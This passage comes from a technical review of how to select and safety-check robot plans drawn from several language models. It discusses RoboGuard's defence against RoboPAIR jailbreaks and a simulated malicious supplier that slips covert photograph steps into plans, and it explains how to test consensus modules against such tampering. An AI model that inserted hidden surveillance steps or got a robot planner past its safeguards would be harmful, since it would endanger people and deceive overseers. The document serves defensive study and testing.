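A program can't check a plan against "do not physically harm anyone" until somebody specifies what that means in a particular room. RoboGuard uses a separate, trusted language model for this. The model gets the rules and an up-to-date map of the robot's surroundings, but not the user's request, so an attacker can't use the request to mislead it. If the map shows a person and a doorway, the model might write that the robot must never go to the person, and must leave the doorway immediately if it goes there. It writes these constraints in temporal logic, a formal language for statements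 about what must always or eventually happen, and an ordinary program then checks the plan against them.

The researchers tested RoboGuard on a robot whose planner used GPT-4o. They wrote ten versions of each of seven harmful requests, including blocking an emergency exit and secretly watching someone, and tried each in three simulated environments. With prompts from RoboPAIR, a program that searches for wording to get past a model's safety training, the robot complied with 92.3% of the requests without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. The rate with RoboGuard rose to 5.2% when the attacker could see its internal state and adapt to it. RoboGuard didn't block any of ten safe tasks. On a real robot, it stopped all 35 harmful requests tested.

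Most of the remaining risk comes from the trusted model, because the program enforces whatever constraints it receives. In one environment, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time when the model reasoned through each rule before writing a constraint, and 12.8% when it didn't. Ravichandran and colleagues also warn that RoboGuard needs an accurate map. If the camera misses a person, there will be no constraint to protect them.

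When a plan breaks a constraint, RoboGuard replaces it with one that complies. A consensus module should probably refuse instead. If several models agree on a plan that breaks a safety rule, that suggests a problem with the request, the prompt or the rule.

A factory could guard against the photograph without a trusted model. The app could ask users whether they want any photographs, and a fixed rule could reject every plan with a Photograph step if they say no. That would stop Keramat and colleagues' simulated attack even if all four suppliers took part.

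### A model as safety judge

Because engineers can't write rules for every danger, PROTEA, the system by Altaweel and colleagues, has a language model judge whether a plan is malicious. To test it, they started with 750 harmless household plans and wrote 91 harmful behaviours to insert. The harmful steps came one after another in the easy cases and had at least five harmless steps between them in the hard ones. A hard case might be a plan to pour detergent into a glass, do other chores, and later pour the detergent into a coffee maker.

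They measured recall, the share of malicious plans that the judge flagged, and precision, the share of flagged plans that were malicious. The table gives both percentages for when the judge read the whole plan at once.

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9 | 95.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2 | 94.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3 | 85.5 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 92.4 | 78.7 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 91.4 | 53.2 |
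| Phi-4 | 90.3 | 50.7 |

The full version of PROTEA removes irrelevant objects from the scene description, then judges one step at a time while keeping track of what has changed. This substantially improved the recall of the three weakest judges, but it made the three best ones flag too many actions, such as a robot walking towards a bin or turning on a second light. Grok-3-mini's precision fell from 92.9% to 68.9%, with no gain in recall. The step-by-step method is therefore worth testing with any new judge, but it isn't a safe default.

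Even the best precision in the table would be much lower in a factory, where nearly all plans are harmless. If half the plans in the test were malicious, Grok-3-mini's results would mean that it flagged about 7% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if one factory plan in 1,000 were malicious, it would raise about 76 false alarms for every real one, and the staff would soon start ignoring its alarms.

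The judge might also miss the photograph, which doesn't fit any of the test's six kinds of harm, such as fire, poisoning and lost belongings. To catch it, the judge would need the user's request and would have to flag any extra step as suspicious. A judge can also make the same mistakes as the planners, especially if it runs on one of the same models.

### Where each check belongs

*Intent-driven LLM ensemble planning for flexible multi-robot manipulation* (Erdogan, Contreras and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines several of these checks when planning how two robot arms should take apart an electric-car battery. A camera program lists the parts it detects and their positions, and a user types a request, such as to remove a particular cell. The language model Qwen3-32B then writes up to six plans, each an ordered list of parts to remove.

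The same model, with a different prompt, acts as verifier. It returns the first plan that meets all the requirements for format and order, or nothing if none does. It doesn't check whether the plans agree, so it can choose one that appeared only once. Next, an ordinary program deletes every part that doesn't match the camera's list exactly, in case the model made it up. The user can edit the final list, and the motion software checks for collisions between the arms before they move.

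The preprint *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025) reports a test of the system on 600 requests across 200 real scenes, with three runs of each. A single plan with no checks was entirely correct 76.1% of the time, compared with 82.4% for six plans with the verifier and the filter. The share with the right first part rose from 86.6% to 89.4%. The filter's contribution was small but statistically significant, and it took almost no time. The six-plan version took about 5.9 times as long as a single plan.

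More than one plan in six was still wrong. The planner and the verifier were the same model, so the verifier would tend to miss the planner's mistakes. The filter checks only whether each part exists. It can also create an error, because it deletes single items and keeps the rest. If the model copies a screw's position incorrectly, the filter deletes the screw from the list, and the arm may pull at a cell that is still screwed down. Rejecting the whole list would be safer.

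Erdogan and colleagues were right to put the filter after the verifier, since a verifier that writes out the chosen plan can introduce errors. In any system, the last automatic check should be an ordinary program that examines the exact plan the robots will receive.

In the factory, the format check and the validator should run before the comparison, because invalid plans can score well by resembling one another. If three models propose painting before scanning and one proposes scanning first, which is the correct order, running the validator first removes the three invalid plans.

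If the validator removes every plan but one, there is nothing to compare the remaining plan with, and it may have come from the attacker. For example, the three honest models might put painting too early, while the malicious supplier returns the right order with a photograph step added. The validator would remove the three honest plans, and the tampered plan would pass if the threshold were a majority of the remaining plans. The module should therefore require a fixed number of matching plans, such as three, however many the validator has removed.

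The safety rules, the simulation and the judge can run after the module has selected a plan, so that each needs to run only once. If the selected plan fails, the module should refuse rather than try the runner-up, which may well have the same problem.

A person should approve irreversible steps, such as Cut and Paint. Asking for approval of every Navigate step would teach people to click "yes" without reading. The preprint reports that non-experts got what they intended after reviewing the system's list, although only seven people took part. Reviewing a short list of battery parts is easier than noticing one extra step in a long plan, so the factory's app should highlight any step that the validator flagged or that some of the models left out.

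Some checks need repeating while the robots work. In one of Ravichandran and colleagues' tests, the user told the robot to find a person and run into them. The map showed nobody at first, so RoboGuard had nothing to forbid and let the robot explore. Once the robot found someone, RoboGuard wrote a new constraint and blocked the collision. The factory's second smart contract could rerun the safety rules before it starts each step. The operator would have to decide in advance what the robots should do with a half-finished part when a check stops the plan.

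## What experiments on similarity-based selection have found

Of the researchers discussed here, only Keramat and colleagues tested LCS-based selection on robot plans, and their test was small. Most other experiments on selection by agreement used written answers or computer programs. In some, the most typical output was usually a good choice, but in one it was usually a bad one.

### The factory test

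Keramat and colleagues tested their module on 30 requests, each with one accepted plan that human experts had checked. They used Claude as the attacker and to add photographs, and used programs in place of the robots. Replies took about two seconds on average, though some took much longer.

One experiment compared each model's plans with the accepted ones using three similarity measures. Under LCS, Claude's altered plans scored clearly lower than the honest models' plans, while SBERT and TF-IDF did not separate them well. Claude's reputation also fell over the 30 requests under LCS but stayed high under the other two measures.

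Keramat and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms the alternatives, but these results show only that LCS is more sensitive to the alteration. A working module can only compare the plans with one another, and the paper reports that comparison for just one of the 30 requests. For that request, LCS again made Claude's plan stand out.

A bigger gap between scores doesn't necessarily change which plan wins. Three identical honest plans outscore an altered one no matter how small the gap is. SBERT and TF-IDF might therefore have made the same choice as LCS on many of the requests before reputation is taken into account.

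Keramat and colleagues do not report how often the selected plan was correct, or how the module compared with using one model alone. The three honest models were accurate on their own, so a user who chose one of them might have done just as well. The module could still help a user who doesn't know which supplier is malicious, but the paper gives no figure for that benefit.

The researchers also tested only one kind of tampering, in which Claude added photographs from the first request onward, so it never built up a good reputation before tampering. They did not test missing steps, two malicious suppliers or misleading text that reached every model.

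Newer models have since replaced all four and would probably make fewer mistakes on such short plans. The honest plans would then match more often, and a lone photograph would be easier to reject.

### Tampered answers from the same model

Xian and colleagues tested a wider range of tampering in C-LLM, where all ten nodes are supposed to query the same model. Four malicious nodes returned an irrelevant statement in one test, a confusing or wrong version of the real answer in another, and a different model's answer in a third.

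The table shows how often each method selected an unaltered answer on a set of 60 questions, whether or not that answer was correct. The ranges cover the language models tested. Choosing a node at random would select an unaltered answer 60% of the time.

| What the malicious nodes returned | Majority vote | TF-IDF | SBERT | SBERT with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant statement | 80–93% | 68–100% | 98–100% | 100% |
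| A confusing or wrong version | 73–92% | 57–98% | 77–98% | 98–100% |
| Another model's answer | 55–97% | 30–82% | 72–98% | 88–100% |

SBERT almost always rejected irrelevant statements, even without the weights. It was less reliable at rejecting plausible answers, which are closer to what an attacker would send to a factory. Adding the weights closed most of that gap, but the same four nodes cheated throughout, so the test did not cover a node that builds a good record before cheating.

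The answer format mattered too. On physics questions, the nodes returned only the letter of their chosen option. When the malicious nodes gave wrong answers, a majority vote selected an unaltered answer at least 95% of the time, while SBERT without weights did so 73% to 100% of the time. Robot-and-skill plans are more like these short answers than free text, so exact matching is worth including in any test of the factory's module.

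### Fourteen models write a program

*Enhancing LLM Code Generation with Ensembles* (Mahmud, Duan and Yang, 2025) applied the row-sum rule to computer programs. The paper's system, EnsLLM, has 14 models each write one program for the same problem. It discards programs with syntax errors before comparing the rest.

The similarity score is the average of a CodeBLEU score and a behaviour score. CodeBLEU compares the structure of the code and how data moves between variables. For the behaviour score, a testing tool called CrossHair searches for inputs on which two programs behave differently. The behaviour score starts at 1 and drops by 0.1 for each such input found, to a minimum of 0.

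The researchers used HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, and 511 harder problems from LiveCodeBench. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Method | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model (GPT-4o) | 83.5 | 43.4 |
| EnsLLM with the five best models | 87.2 | 48.3 |
| EnsLLM with all 14 models | 90.2 | 50.2 |
| All 14, comparing only the code | 85.9 | 49.5 |
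| All 14, comparing only behaviour | 89.6 | 47.9 |
| Ideal selector | 90.9 | 53.8 |

An ideal selector would get the same score with the five best models as with all 14, so the other nine solved no additional problems. They still raised EnsLLM's score, presumably by writing programs that resembled the correct ones. Weaker models don't always help, as the Colombian-law vote by Manrique and colleagues showed.

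Comparing behaviour worked better than comparing code on HumanEval but worse on LiveCodeBench. Combining the two gave the best result on both, although on HumanEval the combination solved only one more problem than behaviour alone. Mahmud and colleagues chose to weight the two equally after trying five settings on these same problems, so the combined scores may be slightly too high.

### The 28 problems that only one model solved

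Mahmud and colleagues report that EnsLLM returned a correct program for all 121 HumanEval problems that at least two models solved. On another 28 problems, only one model was right, and EnsLLM chose that model's program 27 times. This is surprising for a rule that rewards agreement, and picking at random from the 14 programs would have found the correct one only about twice.

The headline result depends on this claim. The 121 and 27 successes add up to 148 of 164 problems, or 90.2%. If EnsLLM had found only half of the 28 lone correct programs, it would have scored 82.3%, below GPT-4o.

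The only correct program can be selected if each of the others makes a different small mistake, as in the earlier example of three plans that each left out a different step.

For selection by similarity to work 27 times out of 28, the other models would have to make the same mistake very rarely. Mahmud and colleagues attribute the one failure to three models making similar mistakes. But most studies that have measured shared errors found them, among both models and programmers, much more often than that success rate would allow, so similarity alone is not a convincing explanation.

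The reported counts are also inconsistent. GPT-4o's score of 83.5% means it solved 137 problems. The other models together solved at most 121 of those, so GPT-4o alone solved at least 16. By the same reasoning, GPT-4 alone solved at least 14, GPT-3.5 at least five and CoPilot at least one. At least 36 problems therefore had a single correct program, but the reported count is 28.

The overall score could still be right, because the researchers measured it by running the selected programs against tests. But the 27 successes are not good evidence that a consensus module can usually find a correct plan that only one model wrote.

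### The popularity trap

Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, found that choosing the most similar programs worked very badly. Ten fairly small open models from five families each wrote ten programs per problem, which gave up to 100 candidates. The researchers then selected ten and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed its tests.

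They scored each program by its total similarity to the rest and compared several ways of using the scores. One method took the ten highest-scoring programs and another took the ten lowest. A third aimed for diversity. It started with the highest- and lowest-scoring programs and repeatedly added the one that differed most from those already chosen. As a baseline, they ignored similarity and took the first program from each model.

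The table shows the number of problems solved with CodeBLEU as the similarity measure. The task in Defects4J and HumanEval-Java is to repair faulty Java functions, and in LiveCodeBench it is to write new programs.

| Programs selected | Defects4J (525) | HumanEval-Java (164) | LiveCodeBench (454) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most similar | 25 | 69 | 103 |
| Ten least similar | 129 | 109 | 107 |
| One from each model | 97 | 123 | 169 |
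| Ten diverse programs | 164 | 127 | 160 |
| Ideal selector | 205 | 141 | 185 |

Models often produce similar wrong programs, so selecting for similarity favours those and leaves out correct ones. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues call this the popularity trap. On Defects4J, the ten most similar programs included a working repair for only 25 of the 205 bugs that at least one candidate fixed, while the diverse selection included one for 164. On LiveCodeBench, however, taking one program from each model solved nine more problems than the diverse selection.

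### How far the two studies conflict

Much of the difference comes from how the studies count success. EnsLLM returns one program, which has to be right, while Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues return ten and need only one to pass. Ten different programs offer several chances of a pass, even if most are wrong, whereas ten near-copies offer little more than one because they usually pass or fail together.

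The programs came from beam search, which keeps a model's most probable outputs and involves no random choices. Those outputs often differ only slightly, so near-copies were probably common.

Suppose ten models each write ten programs, and programs from different models always have a similarity of 0.6. One model's programs have a similarity of 0.98 to one another, while every other model's have a similarity of 0.80. The first model's programs each have a row sum of 63.8 and the rest have 62.2, so the first model takes the top ten places whether or not its programs work. The factory avoids this by asking each model for only one plan, unless two products use the same underlying model.

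But the number of programs selected explains only part of the result. The highest-scoring program is always among the ten most similar ones, so returning only that program would have fixed at most 25 of the Defects4J bugs. The researchers do not report how many bugs one randomly chosen program would fix, so their results don't show whether the highest-scoring program was a worse single choice than another.

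The tasks also differ in difficulty. On HumanEval, most problems had several correct programs, which could raise one another's similarity scores. On Defects4J, the best of the ten models fixed 112 of 525 bugs, and all ten together fixed 205. When most candidates are wrong, the program most similar to the others will often be wrong too.

The similarity measure probably made this worse. Every candidate repair is an edited copy of the same faulty function, so two repairs can look almost identical even if only one works. A repair that changes very little may score well because it resembles the other candidates. Neither CodeBLEU nor CodeBERTScore, the embedding-based measure that Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues also tried, runs the programs to see what they do.

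The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) makes a related criticism of voting, that it ignores what a repair contains and favours whatever the model is biased towards. This matters less for the fixed-answer questions that Liu used, because correct answers there match once the program has cleaned up their format.

The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A user who can test ten programs should want variety, while a factory that can send only one plan to its robots needs the best single choice. The popularity trap is still a serious risk for the factory, because a module that compares only the wording of plans may favour a common mistake.

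### Comparing behaviour matters more than the selection rule

In *Semantic Voting*, Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026) separated the effect of the similarity measure from that of the selection rule. For each of 18 combinations of model, thinking level and benchmark, they ran the candidate programs on inputs written by a language model and compared what the programs did.

The best method that used these runs beat a majority vote based on output patterns by 19 to 52 percentage points in every combination. But once the researchers had run the programs, the selection rule made little difference, as clustering, weighted voting and the behaviour-based version of the row sum had statistically indistinguishable results. For a factory, this suggests putting more effort into the simulator or the description of the robots' actions than into the formula that combines the scores.

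In one set of tests, more thinking raised the majority vote's accuracy by 12 points, but the behaviour-based methods stayed level or did slightly worse because the candidates became less varied.

Agreement in behaviour is still weaker evidence than a good check of the result. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) compared the behaviour-based row sum with a rule that picks the program passing the most tests, which are also written by a language model. The test-based rule consistently did better. The factory's nearest equivalent to these tests is the plan validator.

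### Choosing one repair from several systems

The most useful later test for the factory comes from *A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers also studied software patches, but required each method to return only one. Their main pools contained patches for bugs from real software projects, with patches from six systems for 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified and from seven models for 300 bugs in SWE-bench Multilingual. They also used ten candidate patches for each of 371 Defects4J bugs.

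One method they tested was the medoid, with similarity based on the words and symbols in each patch. The table gives the number of bugs for which the selected patch passed the tests.

| Method | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Defects4J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice, on average | 388 | 212 | 47 |
| Best single source | 396 | 218 | 62 |
| Medoid | 403 | 219 | 73 |
| PatchFusion, the researchers' method | 426 | 236 | 87 |

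The medoid beat random choice on all three sets, including Defects4J, where Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues had found the popularity trap. This shows that the medoid can be a reasonable single choice even on hard repairs and with a measure that compares only text. It doesn't overturn their result, because the two studies used different candidates.

Choosing the medoid solved only seven more bugs than the best single system on SWE-bench Verified and one more on Multilingual. An ideal selector would have solved 443 on Verified and 263 on Multilingual, so the medoid missed most of the possible gain. However, a user often doesn't know in advance which system will be best.

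Language model judges gave similar results. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash choose among attempts by Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The chosen attempts solved 78.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 76.8% for the best of the three models and 84.4% for an ideal selector. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a DeepSeek-V4-Pro judge did slightly worse than the medoid on both SWE-bench sets but solved one more bug on Defects4J.

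### Keeping the parts that several models agree on

Yang and colleagues' PatchFusion did better than the medoid by examining the files and edits in each patch. It groups patches that change related files in similar ways and picks a representative from the strongest group. It then tries to rebuild that patch using only individual edits that appear in more than one candidate.

Most of the gain on SWE-bench Verified came from better grouping and selection, which solved 421 bugs. Rebuilding the patches solved five more. One of these was a bug in Django, a web framework, that needed changes in two places. All six candidates failed, but three had the right change for the first place and three had it for the second. PatchFusion combined the two changes into a patch that worked.

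A similar method could remove a photograph that only one supplier had added to a plan. But it could also remove a necessary scan that only one model had included, so the validator would have to check the rebuilt plan.

Asking a language model to combine the candidates was much less successful. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 396 bugs on SWE-bench Verified when it chose a patch, but only 317 when it wrote a new one. In 96 cases, the new patch was too malformed to apply. In other cases, it replaced a correct candidate with a patch that failed.

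Before the rebuilding step, PatchFusion failed to select a correct patch for 55 SWE-bench bugs that had one among the candidates. In 42 of those cases, it chose the group containing the correct patch but picked a similar patch that failed. A consensus module could likewise find the right group of plans and then choose the tampered version with an extra Cut.

### Correct outputs often differ

Unlike the factory's requests, software bugs often have several correct repairs. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026) compared patches from four models: Claude Opus 5, GPT 5.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max. GPT and DeepSeek matched most often, but their patches were identical for only 36% to 37% of the bugs that both had fixed.

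An exact-match vote would therefore count many pairs of correct patches as disagreeing. Plans that specify robots and skills should match more often than patches because they are shorter and use a fixed vocabulary.

*Self-Consistency for LLM-Based Motion Trajectory Generation and Verification* (2026) tested methods for working out, from a model's own samples, which variations in a movement are harmless and should count as the same movement. One method started with a strict definition of "the same" and loosened it until most samples matched. It found the right definition 49% of the time. Another started with a loose definition and tightened it until the majority group began to break up. It found the right definition 72% of the time.

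The strict method usually failed by treating acceptable variations as different, partly because the model's samples did not cover all of them. The loose method usually failed by treating real differences as acceptable variations, which would be more dangerous in a factory because the module might accept a harmful change.

### Repeated runs of an agent

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) studied sequences of actions, which resemble robot plans more than programs do. An agent answered 200 questions that each required facts from several documents. It could search for a document, retrieve its text or finish with an answer. Mehta ran the agent ten times per question with each of four models.

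The same model often took different routes to an answer, averaging 2.3 to 4.2 distinct action sequences per question. Depending on the model, accuracy was 82% to 87% on questions where it used at most two sequences, but only 41% to 65% where it used four or more. Some of this gap arose because harder questions produced more varied behaviour. After Mehta accounted for difficulty, the link between varied behaviour and lower accuracy remained for three models but disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

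Mehta then tested two ways to use agreement among three runs: taking the most common final answer, and answering only if all three runs gave the same one. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | One run correct | Majority correct | Correct when all three agree | Questions answered when all three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5 | 82.2 | 87.8 | 61.8 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 88.1 | 55.2 |
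| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6 | 75.6 | 87.2 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 72.3 | 73.4 | 64.7 |

Voting barely helped. Mehta attributes this to early wrong actions, such as a poor search, that can misdirect the whole run and that the same model tends to repeat. Abstention worked much better for three of the models, although it left roughly 40% to 45% of the questions unanswered. It hardly helped Gemini, which often gave the same wrong answer in all three runs.

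Each set of runs came from a single model, so a pool of models from different companies might gain more from voting. When deciding whether to abstain, Mehta compared final answers, not the actions that led to them. Two runs could therefore agree even if one had taken an unnecessary or harmful step. Such a step would matter much more for a robot than for an agent that only looks things up.

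## Testing a module before relying on it

The published experiments used other requests, models and kinds of tampering, so a factory operator can't use them to predict how well a consensus module would work there. The operator can find out by testing the module on a few hundred of the factory's own requests. The operator has to check whether the selected plans are correct more often than one good model's plans, and how often the module selects a tampered plan.

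### Collecting the requests

Most of the test requests should be a random sample of real user requests. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. The factory needs to know the accuracy on the wider range, and invented requests may be easier than real ones.

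The operator should add two smaller sets and score them separately. One contains requests with several correct plans, such as two jobs that the robots can do in either order. The other contains requests the module should refuse, such as polishing a part when no robot can polish.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) uses 40 possible planning tasks and 10 impossible ones. Each impossible task is a possible one with a small change, such as removing the only truck in a city. The models tested, versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, recognised that a task was impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts. Newer models would probably do better. When the models had to write a whole plan at once, 13 of their 22 correct refusals came from a single task, so a factory needs to test a module with several kinds of impossible request.

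A single reference plan is enough only when a request has one correct plan. For other requests, the operator can accept any plan that passes the VAL validator, as *ProtoReasoning* (2025) does when training models. But a plan that includes an unrequested photograph would also pass, so each request needs a list of permitted steps too.

People should check a sample of the marks. Chen's first marking program picked out the wrong letter from long answers, which shifted one model's measured accuracy by 26 percentage points. Chen had saved the answers, so correcting the marks required no new model calls.

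### What to record

For each request, the operator should save the prompt, each model's exact version, the raw replies and the plans extracted from them. The operator should also save the similarity matrix, the consensus and reputation scores, the module's choice, the result in a simulator, and the time and price of each reply. Ding could not recover which model versions the participants had used, and had to repeat part of the experiment to check that this didn't explain the results.

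Models can reply differently to the same request, so it is worth running each request about three times. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether a small Llama model would refuse harmful requests. A single run matched the majority result of 20 runs 92.5% of the time, and three runs matched it 95% of the time. Repeats show how consistent the module is, but they don't count as extra requests when the operator calculates how certain the results are.

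### The figures to report

| Figure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the selected plan | Share of possible requests on which the module passed on a correct plan |
| Accuracy of the best single model | Share of the same requests on which that model was right |
| Accuracy of an ideal selector | Share of the same requests on which at least one model was right |
| Tampered plans selected | Of the requests with a tampered plan in the pool, the share on which the module passed one on |
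| Correct plans refused | Of the requests on which a correct plan ranked first, the share on which the module refused it |
| Accuracy at each level of agreement | Share of top-ranked plans that were correct, calculated separately for two, three and four matching plans |

The operator should choose the best single model on a separate set of requests. Otherwise, part of the top-scoring model's lead may be due to luck. For impossible requests, the operator should report the share that the module refused.

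Average agreement is not on the list because it can rise without any gain in accuracy. In the invented results below, four models answer 100 requests, and every wrong plan is the correct five-step plan without the scan. Of the 12 requests in the second row, B, C and D are each wrong on four.

| Requests | Model A | Models B, C and D | Module's choice | A's consensus score | Selected plan's consensus score |
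|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Right | All right | Right | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 12 | Right | One wrong | Right | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 8 | Right | All wrong | Wrong | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| 6 | Wrong | All right | Right | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| 4 | Wrong | All wrong | Wrong | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The selected plans have an average consensus score of 3.95, compared with 3.89 for A's plans, but the module is right on 88 requests and A is right on 90. B, C and D are each right on 84, and an ideal selector would be right on 96. The module always picks the plan with the highest consensus score, so its average can't be lower than any single model's, and the higher score isn't evidence that it picks better plans.

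Agreement still helps predict whether a plan is correct in this example. When all four plans match, they are correct 95% of the time (70 of 74), compared with 69% (18 of 26) for the selected plan when only three match. Requiring four matching plans would stop 8 of the module's 12 wrong plans but also refuse 18 (20%) of its 88 correct ones.

How often models are right when they agree varies so much between tasks that a factory can't borrow the figures from another task. In *FORUM* (2026), where models had to find a described object in a picture, accuracy was 31%, 60% and 85% when one, two and three models gave the same answer. On three of Gorbett and colleagues' datasets, typically between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. In Ding's experiment, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's repeated attempts agreed on most of the science questions, and the majority answer was wrong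 on 48% of those questions.

### Testing tampering

The operator should test for tampering separately, because a module's results on honest mistakes are little guide to how it handles tampering. Most of the tampering test needs no new model calls. The operator can take a saved plan, add a photograph, put it back in the pool and recompute the matrix. With 300 saved requests, four providers and three kinds of change, this gives 3,600 selections. The operator should not treat these as independent results, because they come from only 300 requests.

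The test should vary three things:

- **The size of the change.** The smallest changes are one added photograph, one added Cut and one missing scan. Larger ones replace half the plan or all of it. The operator should try each in short and long plans, and put added steps wherever they lower the consensus score least.
- **The number of altered providers.** The operator should start with none, then alter each provider in turn, then each pair. Pairs need two versions, one in which both providers make the same change and one in which they make different changes.
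- **The shared input.** The operator adds a false note to the scene description that all the models read. This part does need new model calls, because the models have to respond to the note.

If the module uses reputation, some runs should start with a long series of honest plans from the provider that later cheats.

A result of "no tampered plans selected" depends on how the operator looked for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked and how many patients they studied when a drug trial reports no side effects. The operator knows which step each edited plan contains, so a program can search the selected plan for it. When a false note misleads the models, the program has to search for whatever was requested in the note.

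### Comparing the module with simpler methods

Comparing the module with exact-match voting on the same four plans shows whether partial similarity improves the choice. Comparing it with a single model shows whether the module is worth having. For tampering, the fair comparison is with a model chosen at random, because the user doesn't know which provider is malicious. If one of the four providers is malicious, a random choice gives the user its plan 25% of the time.

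The strongest competitor may be one model with a plan validator. The operator can let the model try up to four times and use the first plan that passes, which takes no more model calls than the module does. But if the same validator also marks the test, no plan this method returns can be marked wrong. People should therefore mark these plans, or the marking program should use a more complete description of the factory than the validator does. This method also offers no protection if the model's supplier tampers by adding a photograph, so the operator needs both accuracy and tampering results for every method.

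### How many requests are enough

Suppose a module makes no mistakes on 30 requests, the number in Keramat and colleagues' benchmark. If its true failure rate is p and failures are independent, the chance of a clean result on n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095

A module that fails on 9.5% of requests would still pass such a test without a mistake one time in 20. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this limit for small medical trials in which no patient has a side effect.

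To bring the limit down to 1%, 0.99ⁿ must be at most 0.05. Dividing the logarithm of 0.05 by the logarithm of 0.99 gives 298.1, so the factory needs 299 requests without a failure, or 473 if one fails. The same calculation applies to tampering. If the module rejects every tampered plan in 30 tests, the result is still compatible with its selecting up to 9.5% of tampered plans.

The usual error bars hide this problem because the standard formula gives a margin of zero when every answer is right (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*). For small tests, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. For the 88 correct plans in the invented example, the Wilson interval runs from about 80% to 93%. They also warn against treating related questions as independent, so ten rewordings of one painting job shouldn't count as ten requests.

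Comparing two methods on the same requests is more precise than comparing their separate intervals, because only the requests on which they differ matter. In the invented example, A is right and the module wrong on eight requests, and the reverse is true on six. A fair coin would split 14 tosses at least that unevenly 79% of the time, so the example gives no reason to prefer either. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues calculated that with 40 tasks and 20 planned comparisons, a difference had to be at least 25 percentage points to be statistically significant. A factory that plans only one comparison could detect a smaller difference, but 40 requests would still be too few to detect a gain of a few points.

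A small test also leaves uncertainty about the co-failure rate β, the share of requests that every model gets wrong, which limits any selector's accuracy. If at least one model is right on each of 30 requests, β could still be as high as 9.5%. Chen found that at least one model was right on each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, which still allows a β of nearly 3%. Five joint failures on 63 programming problems gave a range for β of 2.6% to 17.6%.

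The lower end of the range also sets an upper limit on how much a module could help. In the invented example, all four models fail on 4 of 100 requests, which gives a range for β of 1.1% to 9.9%. Even at 1.1%, no selector could be right more than 98.9% of the time, 8.9 points above A's measured 90%. The operator can calculate this limit before starting work on the module, because it requires only the models' marked plans.

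Random sampling is impractical for very rare failures, because showing that a module fails less than once in 100,000 requests would take about 300,000 without a failure. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) suggests concentrating the tests where failures cluster. In the factory, those might be requests to paint a part that someone still needs to scan. The module will fail more often on these requests than on ordinary ones, so the operator has to adjust for how often the riskier requests occur.

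### Cost and delay

Calling the models for such a test costs little. Running 300 requests three times on four models takes 3,600 calls. At the average of $0.007 per attempt that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues paid for written plans, that comes to about $25, although newer models may cost more. Chen's reported experiments, with up to 67 models, cost about $270, or about $560 including earlier attempts. A factory will probably spend more on people to check the answers than on the models.

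In daily use, the module in the invented example would make 4.5 model calls per correct plan, compared with 1.1 for A alone.

The module also has to wait for its slowest model. *Late but Valuable* (2026) found that a model's speed can change between tests. In one block of requests, the slowest tenth of replies from a fast version of Claude Haiku took more than 4.6 seconds, while in the other blocks the cutoff for the slowest tenth was between 1.4 and 1.9 seconds.

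If each of four models independently misses a deadline 10% of the time, at least one will miss it on 34% of requests. The operator should therefore report how often the whole module meets the deadline. Another useful measure is the straggler gap from *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026), the difference between the slowest reply and the average one.

If the first three plans match and reputation doesn't affect the choice, the module doesn't have to wait for the fourth plan, because it can't change the result. At least two models would miss the deadline on only 5% of requests, so stopping early would avoid most of the delay whenever the first three plans agree, though the factory would still pay for the late reply.

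### When a supplier changes its model

A test result applies only to the models tested, and suppliers can change those without notice. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reviewed nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered versioned names, but only five documented names that kept customers on a fixed version. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one the company had evaluated. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" while replacing the model behind it. Six of the nine also had terms that restrict benchmarking or might discourage it, so a factory should read its contracts before testing.

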